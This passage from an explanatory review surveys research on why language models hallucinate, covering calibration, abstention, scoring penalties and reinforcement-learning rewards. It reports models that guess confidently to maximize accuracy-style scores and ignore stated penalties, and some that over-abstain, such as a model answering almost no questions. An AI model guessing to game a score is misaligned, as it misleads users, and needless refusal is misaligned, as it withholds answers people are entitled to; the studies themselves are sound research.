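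The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each question has one correct answer with one way to write it, and that nothing else in the data hints at that answer. Kalai and colleagues expect real data, with their mistakes and many ways of stating a fact, to produce more errors than the bound. Hints can reduce errors. A surname can suggest a birthplace, for instance, so a model may guess some unseen facts better than chance.

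The theorem also assumes that users ask about the same people, in the same proportions, as in the training data. The *Nature* paper calls a similar assumption unrealistic and again expects more errors when the assumption fails. That isn't obvious, because users who mostly ask about famous people should see fewer errors. The 20% figure is an illustration, not a measurement of any real corpus.

Putting more abstentions into the training data doesn't solve the problem, because a calibrated model abstains about a given person only at the rate found in the training text. People write "I don't know" when they don't know a fact themselves, which has little to do with whether the fact is missing from a model's training data.

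### A test with controlled data

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. A monofact is a fact that occurs exactly once, so their monofact rate corresponds to the singleton rate. They began with bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence only from the one before it. The training data were 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, and the film's title, director, genre and year. Each model then generated 10,000 statements. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

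That is half the increase one would see if the hallucination rate equalled the monofact rate. This is consistent with the theory, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the monofact rate. But the experiment therefore supports the direction of the relationship, not its exact size. Miao and Kearns say they use the bound as a guide and do not strictly check it.

They then fine-tuned four small language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies with monofact rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. Again, fewer monofacts meant less hallucination. They also tried deliberately miscalibrating T5-Small. At a monofact rate of 27.65%, they trained it normally for two thirds of the run and then repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. The share of false statements fell by roughly 40%, and the model's accuracy when prompted for particular facts stayed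 about the same.

The 40% improvement did not extend to the two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current assistants. Late repetition made them hallucinate more, and early repetition reduced hallucination by only 8–10%. All four models are also tiny and old by today's standards. *PNAS* published the paper in February 2026 and lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, initials that match Kalai and Vempala, who proved the theorem. They were well placed to check the work but also had a stake in it.

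The repetition experiment reduced hallucination without abstention or a change in scoring. It worked by making the models more likely to talk about facts they had learned well. This helps when a model can choose its subject, as it could when generating biographies, but much less when a user asks about a particular person. That fits the finding that accuracy on prompted facts didn't improve.

### Errors that come from a poor model

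Some errors arise even though the training data contain everything a model needs to avoid them. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 every time, though the correct answer is 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta AI did no better, with answers as high as 7. Language models process text in chunks, here something like D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as individual letters, which makes the letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer.

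In the theory, such cases depend on how well the best possible model of a given type could judge validity. A trigram model, for example, predicts each word from the previous two. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about "he" with "his mind", but both prompts end in "out of", so it can't tell them apart. If the prompts are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

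The singleton rate, the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, does not easily explain invented references. Authors publicise their work, so most publications appear many times and the rate should be low. Yet models have often hallucinated references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor models could be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database, but they don't test this explanation. If it is right, the singleton rate understates the problem even for well-documented facts. Their preprint also lists causes unrelated to rare facts, including questions too hard to compute and misconceptions the model copies from its training data.

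A penalty for wrong answers would give a model a reason to abstain when asked to count letters, and abstaining would be better than answering 7. But letting the model spell out the word removes the error, so it can answer instead of abstaining.

### Why post-training can escape the bound

All of this concerns base models, which have only been through pretraining. The bound subtracts δ, and developers can make δ as large as they like in post-training. An assistant that says "I don't know" whenever it is unsure no longer imitates the training text, so the bound no longer implies that it must make errors. Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models shouldn't hallucinate, "and hence should be poorly calibrated".

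δ measures the mismatch between a model's output and its training data. Calibration between confidence and correctness is a separate property, and it remains useful because a model needs it to decide when to abstain. An ideal assistant would have a large δ and accurate confidence.

Post-training often makes a model's confidence less reliable. OpenAI's own charts for GPT-4, which the preprint reprints, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds that base models that answer directly are well calibrated about the meaning of their answers, not only about the next word, even with a billion parameters or fewer. Post-training could break this calibration, and so could step-by-step reasoning, which left base models underconfident in mathematics.

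*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% and expected calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1%. Adding the formatting that chat assistants use brought the total increase in calibration error to 15.8%.

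Post-training makes abstention possible but often degrades the signal that should trigger it. A developer therefore can't assume that the base model's good calibration will still be there when a benchmark starts to penalize errors. This degradation isn't inevitable, and a later section covers training that rewards abstention directly.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues conclude in their preprint that hallucination is inevitable "only for base models". They prove this with the database-and-calculator system from the first section. Several other works argue that it is inevitable for every language model. Most of the disagreement depends on whether the model may abstain.

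Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use an argument that goes back to Georg Cantor. Imagine a table with a row for every language model at every stage of its training and a column for every possible question. Now define the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from what model 1 replies, the correct answer to question 2 differs from what model 2 replies, and so on down the diagonal. A computer could calculate this "truth", yet every model in the table is wrong about it somewhere. A variation makes the correct answer to each question differ from the replies of all the models up to that row, so that every model is wrong infinitely often. (*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* repeats both results, but its proof of the infinite version has a slip. It selects models by the remainder of k divided by k + 1, which is always k, so the proof contradicts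 each model only once.)

The mathematics is sound, but it establishes less than the title suggests. Xu and colleagues define the correct answers so that the models will get some wrong, so the theorem doesn't show that any model must be wrong about birthdays or chemistry. They also give more natural examples, such as listing every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet, which takes more time than current models have when n is large. A model could reply that the list is too long, but their formal definition counts any output other than the one correct output as a hallucination. In their discussion, though, they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also say that the main theorem does not apply to systems that draw on outside knowledge, such as a database.

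A model can also be wrong on infinitely many questions and still be wrong very rarely. There are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, but a model that failed only on those would hardly ever fail in practice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes this position.

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) make abstention part of their theorem in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*. In one of their examples, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments in the shortest possible time. The solution is to use only the treatment that delivers the drug faster, which is easy to identify when the rates are 1/10 and 1/2. But a question can also give each rate as a program that prints its digits one at a time. If the digits keep matching, no finite amount of checking shows whether the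 rates are equal or one is slightly higher.

For such a collection of problems, Bastounis and colleagues prove that a program can answer correctly if each problem comes in only one wording. A program that accepts every equivalent wording and always answers must be wrong infinitely often, even with unlimited time and memory. Detecting those errors is even harder than solving the problems. But they also prove that a program can handle every wording without ever being wrong if it may say "I don't know". The user gives it a time limit, and it either answers with a correct explanation or gives up. If a problem has a single solution, the program will find it given a long enough limit.

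An experiment also supports the structural objection from the first section. Ackermann and Emanuilov report that no false answer to questions about US rivers and philosophers got past their external fact-checker, the Licensing Oracle. They also report that without the checker, the model kept giving false answers even when prompting or fine-tuning had given it the option to abstain.

A checker that passes only what a reliable database confirms will let through few falsehoods almost by design. The two headline figures, perfect abstention precision and zero false answers, don't show how many correct answers the checker blocked. The unaided model abstained imperfectly, which is better evidence, but this doesn't show that a transformer can't learn to abstain better. In practice, the Licensing Oracle is quite similar to the database-and-calculator system that Kalai and colleagues use to argue the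 opposite case. Both avoid falsehoods by declining to answer whatever a trusted source doesn't cover.

These results give no reason to expect new scoring to fail. They rule out a system that answers everything and is always right, which no scoring rule requires. They don't show how many correct answers a model has to withhold to avoid a given number of wrong ones.

### What a penalty removes from 100 questions

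A penalty adds no knowledge, so it can only remove errors that the model can recognise as doubtful. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions that fall into four groups.

| Group | Questions | Model's confidence | Right if it answers | Wrong if it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 50 | 97% | 50 | 0 |
| Confidently wrong | 10 | 97% | 0 | 10 |
| Doubtful, probably right | 20 | 70% | 14 | 6 |
| Doubtful, probably wrong | 20 | 20% | 4 | 16 |

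These numbers are invented to illustrate the trade-off. The model is well calibrated on the doubtful questions but overconfident on the rest, where its stated confidence is 97% and it gets 50 out of 60 right. It is then allowed to answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t, which is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9.

| Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Total score at the matching penalty |
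|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 (accuracy scoring) | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68 |
| t = 0.5 | 64 | 16 | 20 | 48 |
| t = 0.9 | 50 | 10 | 40 | −40 |

Moving from accuracy scoring to a threshold of 0.5 halves the errors and loses only four correct answers. Raising the threshold to 0.9 is a worse trade-off, since it removes six more errors but loses 14 more correct answers. Most users would probably want those 14 answers when asking about a film's release date, but they might not when asking about a drug dose.

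Ten errors remain at either threshold. Raising the threshold above 97% would remove them, but it would also remove all 50 known answers, because the model's confidence is the same for both groups. At a penalty of 9, the errors subtract 90 points and put the model's score below that of a program that always abstains. To remove them while keeping the known answers, the developer would have to correct what the model has learned, let it look things up, or find a better signal of when it is wrong.

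If the model could perfectly distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones, it would give 68 correct answers, abstain on 32 questions and make no errors. So in this example, abstaining loses correct answers and leaves some errors only because the model makes this distinction imperfectly.

The errors that Theorem 3 predicts should mostly fall into the doubtful groups. If a calibrated model has never seen someone's birthday, it should spread its probability over 365 dates and give none of them much confidence. DeepSeek-V3's three different guesses at Kalai's birthday look like an example. A base model can't avoid these errors, but abstaining should remove them with the fewest correct answers lost. Misconceptions copied from the training data are more likely to be confident errors, since the model may have read the same falsehood many times.

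### How well models detect their own ignorance

The size of each group in a real model has to be measured. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that nothing inside a transformer corresponds to "I don't know". If so, a model could abstain at the right times only by luck. Research on the internal workings of language models contradicts their claim.

In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a circuit, active by default, that makes it decline to answer. *Entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a write-up of related experiments on a small Google model, summarises Anthropic's finding that internal features for "known entities" suppress this circuit when a question mentions something familiar, so the model answers. Anthropic's researchers suggested that hallucinations often occur when this suppression goes wrong. For example, a name may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal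 even though the model hasn't learned the fact the user wants.

*Do I Know This Entity?*, a 2025 paper by Ferrando and colleagues, describes a similar mechanism in more detail. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into separate components, and found directions that indicate whether the model recognises an entity such as an athlete or a film. Changing the activity along those directions could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent attributes for entities it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Training for abstention could therefore build on an existing signal that affects whether the model abstains.

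But a model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about it. In the experiments, the small Google model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when asked in Arabic, and the steering mechanism still worked on this wrong fact.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that this is a general problem. It separates hallucinations that have no basis in what the model has learned from those that rest on a misleading association. For example, a model might name the city where a scientist spent most of her career when asked where she was born. Standard detection methods fail on hallucinations that rest on such associations because the model's internal states largely overlap with those behind correct answers. In both cases, the model is recalling something it has learned. Hallucinations with no such basis are easier to distinguish from correct answers. This supports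 a weaker version of Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim, in which models have a usable signal of whether they are recalling something but a much poorer one of whether it is true.

Models can make many confident errors on hard questions. In mid-2025, according to Kalai and colleagues, every reported accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam was below 30%, and most models had a calibration error above 70%, because they expressed high confidence in answers that were mostly wrong. Abstaining below a confidence threshold of 0.5, or even 0.9, would not have helped much unless the models had first learned to lower their confidence.

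*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a paper from Google Research, conjectures that models may never separate their true answers from their false ones perfectly. If so, eliminating hallucination by abstaining always means withholding some correct answers, which the paper calls a "utility tax". The paper proposes instead that models answer and mark uncertain answers as tentative. In the 100-question example, the model could give tentative answers to the 20 questions on which it has 70% confidence. The user would then get 14 correct answers and six wrong ones, all marked as tentative. The ten confident errors would carry no warning, because the model's confidence in those answers is high.

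## What models do when the prompt states the penalty

Adding an open rubric to a prompt doesn't change the model's knowledge or its imperfect signal of when it is wrong. If the added words alone make a model withhold doubtful answers, new scoring can reduce hallucination without retraining. Researchers tested this repeatedly in 2025 and 2026 and found that inviting a model to abstain often changes its behaviour substantially, but raising the stated penalty usually changes it much less than the scoring rule requires, and sometimes not at all.

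### What following the rule requires

In the wording that Kalai and colleagues use, a threshold of 75% means telling the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75%, and that an abstention earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, identifies three requirements for following such a rule:

1. Abstaining must be an available reply.
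2. The model must compare the stated threshold with a probability of being correct.
3. The model must have a usable estimate of that probability and base its decision on it.

A high abstention rate shows only that a model is willing to abstain. A model that declined every question would appear to follow the rule at a threshold of 99%, but it would also decline every question at 1%. Moon therefore compares a model's decisions on the same question at different thresholds. If the model's confidence in an answer stays the same, raising the threshold can turn an answer into an abstention but can't turn an abstention into an answer. A model that declines a question at 50% and answers it at 90% is not following the rule.

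### Permission to abstain matters more than the threshold

Moon tested 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four open models, OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Half of the 1,000 questions came from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. At a threshold of 75%, equivalent to a penalty of 3 points per error, all 12 checkpoints scored worse than the zero they would have earned by always abstaining, losing between 0.23 and 1.08 points per question.

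On 500 of the questions, Moon also added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows the average abstention rate of the 12 checkpoints.

| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered it by 5.5 points, so the models answered more when the penalty for errors was higher. On average, a checkpoint's decisions on 13.5% of the questions were inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence, and for one checkpoint the figure was 40%.

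Some of this could happen even if the models were applying the stated threshold correctly. Abstention had little room to rise from 93%, and a model that gave nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right would correctly decline them at every threshold shown. But Moon also tested four other models that abstained on only 38–66% of questions with the extra line, and raising the threshold increased abstention by at most 3.4 points. The 12 checkpoints would also have been wrong to doubt nearly all their answers. A recalibrated estimate, described below, identified 46% of the questions as worth answering at the 50% threshold, and 71% of those answers were right.

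Small changes in wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. With the threshold fixed at 75%, abstention was 24% when Moon expressed the rule as points lost for errors, and 9% when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words. It was 55% when the prompt gave no threshold and just told the model to say "I don't know" if it did not know.

That kind of permission has unpredictable effects on other models too. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told three models to say "I don't know" when uncertain about PopQA questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini answered 29%, and Meta's Llama-3-8B answered 0.2%. Answering so few questions removes nearly all of Llama's hallucinations but also makes it nearly useless.

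### Large penalties that models ignore

Two studies found that much more capable models also did not adjust to the penalty, though without the high abstention rates. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 frontier models on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), medical licensing questions (MedQA) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The prompts allowed abstention, told the models to maximize their expected score and stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions, while their error rates stayed above 10%. At a penalty of 25, a model that gets 90% of its answers right and 10% wrong averages −1.6 points per question, which is worse than abstaining on every question. Models trained for extended reasoning, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, did no better than the others.

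*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties from 0.1 to 100. How often the models abstained hardly changed with the penalty, and neither did their stated confidence. A second prompt, which told the models to abstain if their confidence was too low, had a negligible effect. But both prompts also asked for "your best answer", which may have encouraged guessing.

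Zong and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining as well as the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns α points, a wrong one loses β and an abstention earns γ, answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability of being correct is above (β + γ)/(α + β). They tested GPT-5 mini with four sets of these values, each stated in the prompt. The last column shows wrong answers as a share of the questions the model answered, not of all questions.

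| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Answering pays above | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 41.8% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 44.5% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 42.5% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never | 28.5% |

Multiplying the penalty by 100 had no useful effect. Multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 made the model more selective, but under that scoring abstaining is always the better choice, because even a correct answer scores 39 points less. GPT-5 mini still gave about two thirds of its correct answers.

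This seems to conflict with Moon's results. In the wording of Kalai and colleagues, the threshold is itself the reward for abstaining, yet Moon found that raising it did almost nothing. Moon suggests that *whether* a prompt rewards abstaining may matter more than how large the reward is. This explanation also fits another result from Zong and colleagues, in which a penalty of 1 produced more abstention than no penalty.

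Announcing payoffs can reduce hallucination even if the model barely responds to their size. The full I-CALM prompt asks for a confidence estimate, announces payoffs of +1, −1 and +0.4, and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. On PopQA, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions with this prompt, and its error rate over all questions was about 20%. When Zong and colleagues removed only the payoffs, it answered 76% and its error rate was about 33%. Announcing the payoffs therefore lowered the error rate by about 13 points and the share of questions answered correctly by about 7 points, without any change to the model.

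### Frontier models that respond too little

In their case study of four frontier models, the same ones they used for the consistency check, Kalai and colleagues found that the models responded more to the threshold. On SimpleQA, all four abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. The table gives Kalai and colleagues' scores without the consistency check, as Moon quotes them. The last column is a calculated upper limit.

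| Model | Error rate with no stated rule | Score at L = 3 | Score at L = 9 | Error rate at L = 9, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | −0.05 | −1.50 | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | −0.31 | −1.34 | 20% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | −0.17 | −1.19 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | −0.20 | −1.01 | 16% |

The limit follows from the scoring formula. At L = 9, a model's score is its share of correct answers minus nine times its error rate. GPT-5 got 50% of the questions right when told always to guess. If it got no more right when told to be careful, its score of −1.34 implies an error rate of at most (0.50 + 1.34)/9, or about 20%.

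By this calculation, stating a penalty of 9 cut the error rates of GPT-5 and Grok 4 by more than half, and Claude's by nearly half. This is the best evidence that open rubrics can directly reduce hallucination in leading models. But the models were still far from following the rule, which at this penalty is to answer only when more than 90% likely to be right. At least a quarter of the answers each model gave were wrong.

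Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, also found a partial response to the instructed threshold. They fitted a decision rule to the choices of Gemma 27B, an open Google model, and found that a one-point rise in the model's confidence offset only about 0.66 points of the threshold. This made the model moderately too cautious. Larger models can also be too cautious. According to Moon's summary of the study, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of only 10%.

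### Whether the estimate or the decision fails

A model that scores below zero has answered too often. It may have overestimated its chance of being right, or it may have had a reasonable estimate and ignored the threshold. Moon tried to separate these explanations by giving the model the probability.

The test used 50 questions that the model had already answered. Moon showed the model its own answer, the chance that the answer was correct (80%, for example), and the scoring rule. The model then had to choose whether to answer or abstain. If the chance is 80%, it should answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when the threshold is 90%.

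Moon measured how much the probability of giving the answer fell when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, in cases where the rise should reverse the decision. Moon then subtracted the fall in cases where the decision should stay the same, such as an answer with a 95% chance of being correct. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

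That number slightly overstates the failure, because a model whose thresholds are in the right places but whose responses change gradually around them could score only about 0.2. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 also gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the supplied probability. Even so, the models did much better when Moon removed the question and left only the numbers. They averaged 0.182, and one version of Tulu 3 reached 0.51.

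*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in commercial models. In one condition, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always the best choice. On GPQA, the models refused only 6–42% of the time. When Wu and colleagues replaced the exam question with a pure gamble among four options with the same payoffs, refusals rose to 93–99%. The models could evidently work out that the bet was bad, but they mostly failed to do so while also answering a question.

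Models that do well with a supplied probability don't necessarily make good decisions about real questions either. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, two models outside Moon's main group, scored 0.46 and 0.31 in the test that supplied a probability. But on ordinary questions with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

Wang and colleagues compared each decision with the model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini made the choice its stated confidence called for on only 26% of the questions. The other models ranged from 12% to 62%. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have usable estimates of their own uncertainty but fail to act on them. That gives the models too much credit on this exam. GPT-4.1-mini stated an average confidence of 91%, with a calibration error of 84 percentage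 points, so the estimates themselves were almost useless. The conclusion fits GPQA Diamond better, where nine of the ten models had calibration errors below 26 points.

Moon's test of whether models decline the right questions was less conclusive, because the result changed with the grading method. Many replies gave no real answer but didn't include the words "I abstain" or "I don't know". A language-model grader counted these as abstentions, while a simple text-matching rule found almost no abstentions in three of the four model families. Anyone running a leaderboard that rewards abstention will have to decide which of these replies count.

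### Applying the threshold outside the model

If models are bad at comparing their confidence with the threshold, a program can do it for them. The program prompts the model for its best answer and a confidence estimate, and shows the answer only if the estimate is above the threshold. Wang and colleagues calculated that this would have improved every model's score on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more, but every score would have stayed below the zero that a model gets by always abstaining.

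Wu and colleagues instead split the task into three requests, for the answer, the confidence and the decision whether to answer. With a penalty of 8 on GPQA, this raised GPT-4o's score from −3.21 to −0.05, and on MedQA from 0.16 to 0.48. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt gave no consistent benefit. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also did better with separate requests.

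Moon measured confidence less directly, by having the model label its own answer true or false and taking the probability it gave to "true". These probabilities were too high, so Moon adjusted them using questions with known answers. Moon's program then answered 46%, 17% and 4% of the questions at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, while the prompt with the "I abstain" line answered 7–9% at all three. At 50%, the program scored higher than the prompt for every checkpoint, by an average of 0.067 points, where a correct answer earns 1 point. The average difference was too small to distinguish from zero at 75% and was only 0.006 points at 90%.

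The adjustment also has to suit the questions. When Moon adjusted the estimates on TriviaQA and used them on PopQA with a threshold of 75%, the program answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than always abstaining. An adjustment based on easier questions is likely to be too optimistic on obscure ones, where users most need a warning. Unlike an announced rule, an external threshold also requires somebody to build it, collect labelled questions and pay for the extra requests. It counts as an effect of new scoring only if developers build it to get higher scores.

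### Why the results conflict

Model size explains only part of the disagreement. In three of Moon's model families, the larger model responded more to the threshold when Moon supplied the probability. OLMo 2 32B, which has 32 billion parameters, scored +0.33 under the plain rule at a 75% threshold. But it abstained on 40% of the questions at a 50% threshold and 37% at a 90% threshold, so its good score did not come from adjusting to the rule. The 11 frontier models in the study by Mohamadi and colleagues were presumably even larger, yet they barely responded.

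Wording clearly affects how often a model abstains, but it matters less whether the prompt describes a penalty for errors or a reward for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues tried both in a small check and found similar performance, and Moon's checkpoints abstained at similar rates with both (24% and 20%). Other differences between prompts could explain more of the variation in abstention, such as a request for the "best answer" or a line that limits the reply to two options.

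The kind of question probably matters most. GPT-5-mini got 21% of SimpleQA questions wrong with no stated rule, because it abstained on most of them. On Humanity's Last Exam, judging by its scores in the study by Wang and colleagues, it got more than half of all questions wrong even with penalties of 10 or more. A model may not recognize an obscure person it is asked about, which gives it a reason to decline. With a mathematics or physics problem, it can always attempt a solution, which may look convincing even when it is wrong. This explanation is a conjecture, because none of these studies compared obscure facts with worked problems using the same models and wording, but it would account for the partial success on SimpleQA and the near-total failure on GSM8K and GPQA.

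Mohamadi and colleagues interpret their results as showing that prompts cannot override training that rewards any answer over none. That general claim is too strong, given how much stating the penalty reduced errors on SimpleQA. Their practical conclusion, that models need training to abstain reliably, is easier to defend.

### From stated rules to ordinary use

Most people who ask a chatbot for a date or a dosage don't specify a penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues therefore concede that closed rubrics, which leave the penalty out of the prompt, have the advantage of "ecological validity", meaning that they resemble real use. They still prefer to state the penalty, because a hidden one that doesn't match the stakes can cause the wrong model to rank first.

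They also compare models to students, who guess more on exams than in everyday life. They argue that accuracy scoring keeps models in "exam mode" all the time, and that open rubrics would let models distinguish exams from ordinary use. But a model that can do this can also behave well only in exams, so a high score under an open rubric is weak evidence of how it behaves when the prompt doesn't state the penalty.

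When the prompt states no threshold, users get the model's default. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 27B, by default, tended to abstain when its confidence fell below 38.6%. That corresponds to an error penalty of about 0.6, which is very lenient for a medical question. A company could set a stricter rule for its users in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, but when Wang and colleagues put penalties there, the models largely ignored them. A single penalty would also be wrong for many requests. Wu and colleagues point out that real risk is usually described in words, such as a patient's other illnesses, and a model would have to judge the stakes from those.

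Moon's training trials show how good behaviour under a stated rule can come apart from good behaviour without one. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 2,300 trivia questions, teaching it when to answer at stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. When the prompt gave no rule, the training examples always contained an answer. The resulting model had several problems:

- It answered 17% of the questions at a threshold of 30%, which it had not seen in training, but 31% at the stricter threshold of 50%.
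- At 75%, it answered 1% of the questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to 93–94%.
- With no rule in the prompt, it abstained 6.6 points *less* often than before the training.

Training on four thresholds instead of two helped. Coverage then fell steadily as the threshold rose, from 64% at 30% to 5% at 75%, and the model scored better than it would have by always abstaining at 40% and 60%, two thresholds it had not been trained on. It still failed a test that Moon had set in advance, mainly because its decisions did not match the training rule closely enough. The request for a short reply also made it answer 93% of the questions again. A second approach, training OLMo 3 to state better-calibrated confidence, largely failed. In two of three runs, the model learned to give 29% as its confidence in almost every answer.

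These trials were small and don't show that a large developer would fail. Training another model, Qwen2.5-7B, on two thresholds raised its score at a 75% threshold not used in training from −0.054 to +0.088, though in a single run. Moon's examples trained the model to answer when the prompt stated no rule, so the drop in abstention in that case is also unsurprising. A developer who trained only for a leaderboard with open rubrics, and wanted an assistant that seldom declines a question, would have good reason to build the training data the same way.

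## What happens when guessing or abstaining is rewarded in training

A penalty built into the training reward changes the model, unlike one stated in a prompt, so it could also affect the answers of users who never mention a scoring rule. The usual reward in training for reasoning has no such penalty and depends only on whether the answer is right according to an answer key, as in accuracy scoring.

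### Why "I don't know" is never reinforced

Much of this training uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, a different team from the one behind SimpleQA, explain how it treats abstentions. For each question, training goes through four steps:

1. The model writes several replies, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A program or another model grades each reply and assigns it a reward.
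3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the reply's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that replies with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The table shows the advantages in three invented groups of eight replies, first under the right-or-wrong reward and then with an error penalty of 1. Each cell lists the advantage of a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, in that order.

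| Replies in the group | Right-or-wrong reward | Error penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 correct, 7 wrong, 1 abstention | – / 0 / 0 | – / −0.38 / +2.65 |
| 2 correct, 5 wrong, 1 abstention | +1.73 / −0.58 / −0.58 | +1.60 / −0.73 / +0.44 |
| 5 correct, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | +0.77 / −1.29 / −1.29 | +0.73 / −1.60 / −0.44 |

Under the right-or-wrong reward, the abstention's advantage is never above zero. When none of the eight replies is correct, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. When some are correct, training discourages the abstention just as much as a false answer. Training also reinforces whatever led to a lucky guess, including the tendency to answer instead of abstaining. When Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with this kind of reward, its abstention rate quickly fell to nearly zero.

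With a penalty of 1, abstaining gains when wrong answers outnumber correct ones and loses when they don't. In a group of n replies with c correct and w wrong, the average reward is (c − Lw)/n. An abstention earns 0, which is above that average when c < Lw, or equivalently when c/(c + w) is below L/(1 + L). That is the threshold t. So training encourages abstention on the questions where the scoring rule calls for it, without anyone telling the model how likely it is to be right. (Wei and colleagues describe any group with a correct answer as one that discourages abstention, but the second row is a counterexample.)

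This works only if the model sometimes abstains. If none of the eight replies contains "I don't know", training has no abstention to reinforce, whatever the reward.

### What training for reasoning does to abstention

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They illustrate the problem with a question about how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg/kg, which leaves out the dog's weight. Asking for the weight or pointing out that it is missing would count as abstaining. The 24% average drop in abstention after reasoning training comes from two models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, each compared with the ordinary assistant it was built from. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on.

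That figure is weaker evidence about rewards than it appears, because both reasoning models learned by imitating worked solutions from other models, so reinforcement learning affected them only indirectly. Tülu 3 provides a more direct test because its developers released a version after each stage of post-training. Abstention mostly improved as the model imitated good replies and then learned from preferences between pairs of replies, but it got worse in the last stage, which used reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions where a program can check compliance. The exception was questions with missing context, where abstention had already dropped sharply during the imitation stage.

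The models often seem to detect that a question is unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models expressed uncertainty more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers, which remained definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. As s1.1's reasoning budget grew, its accuracy rose, but its abstention on unanswerable problems stayed flat or fell.

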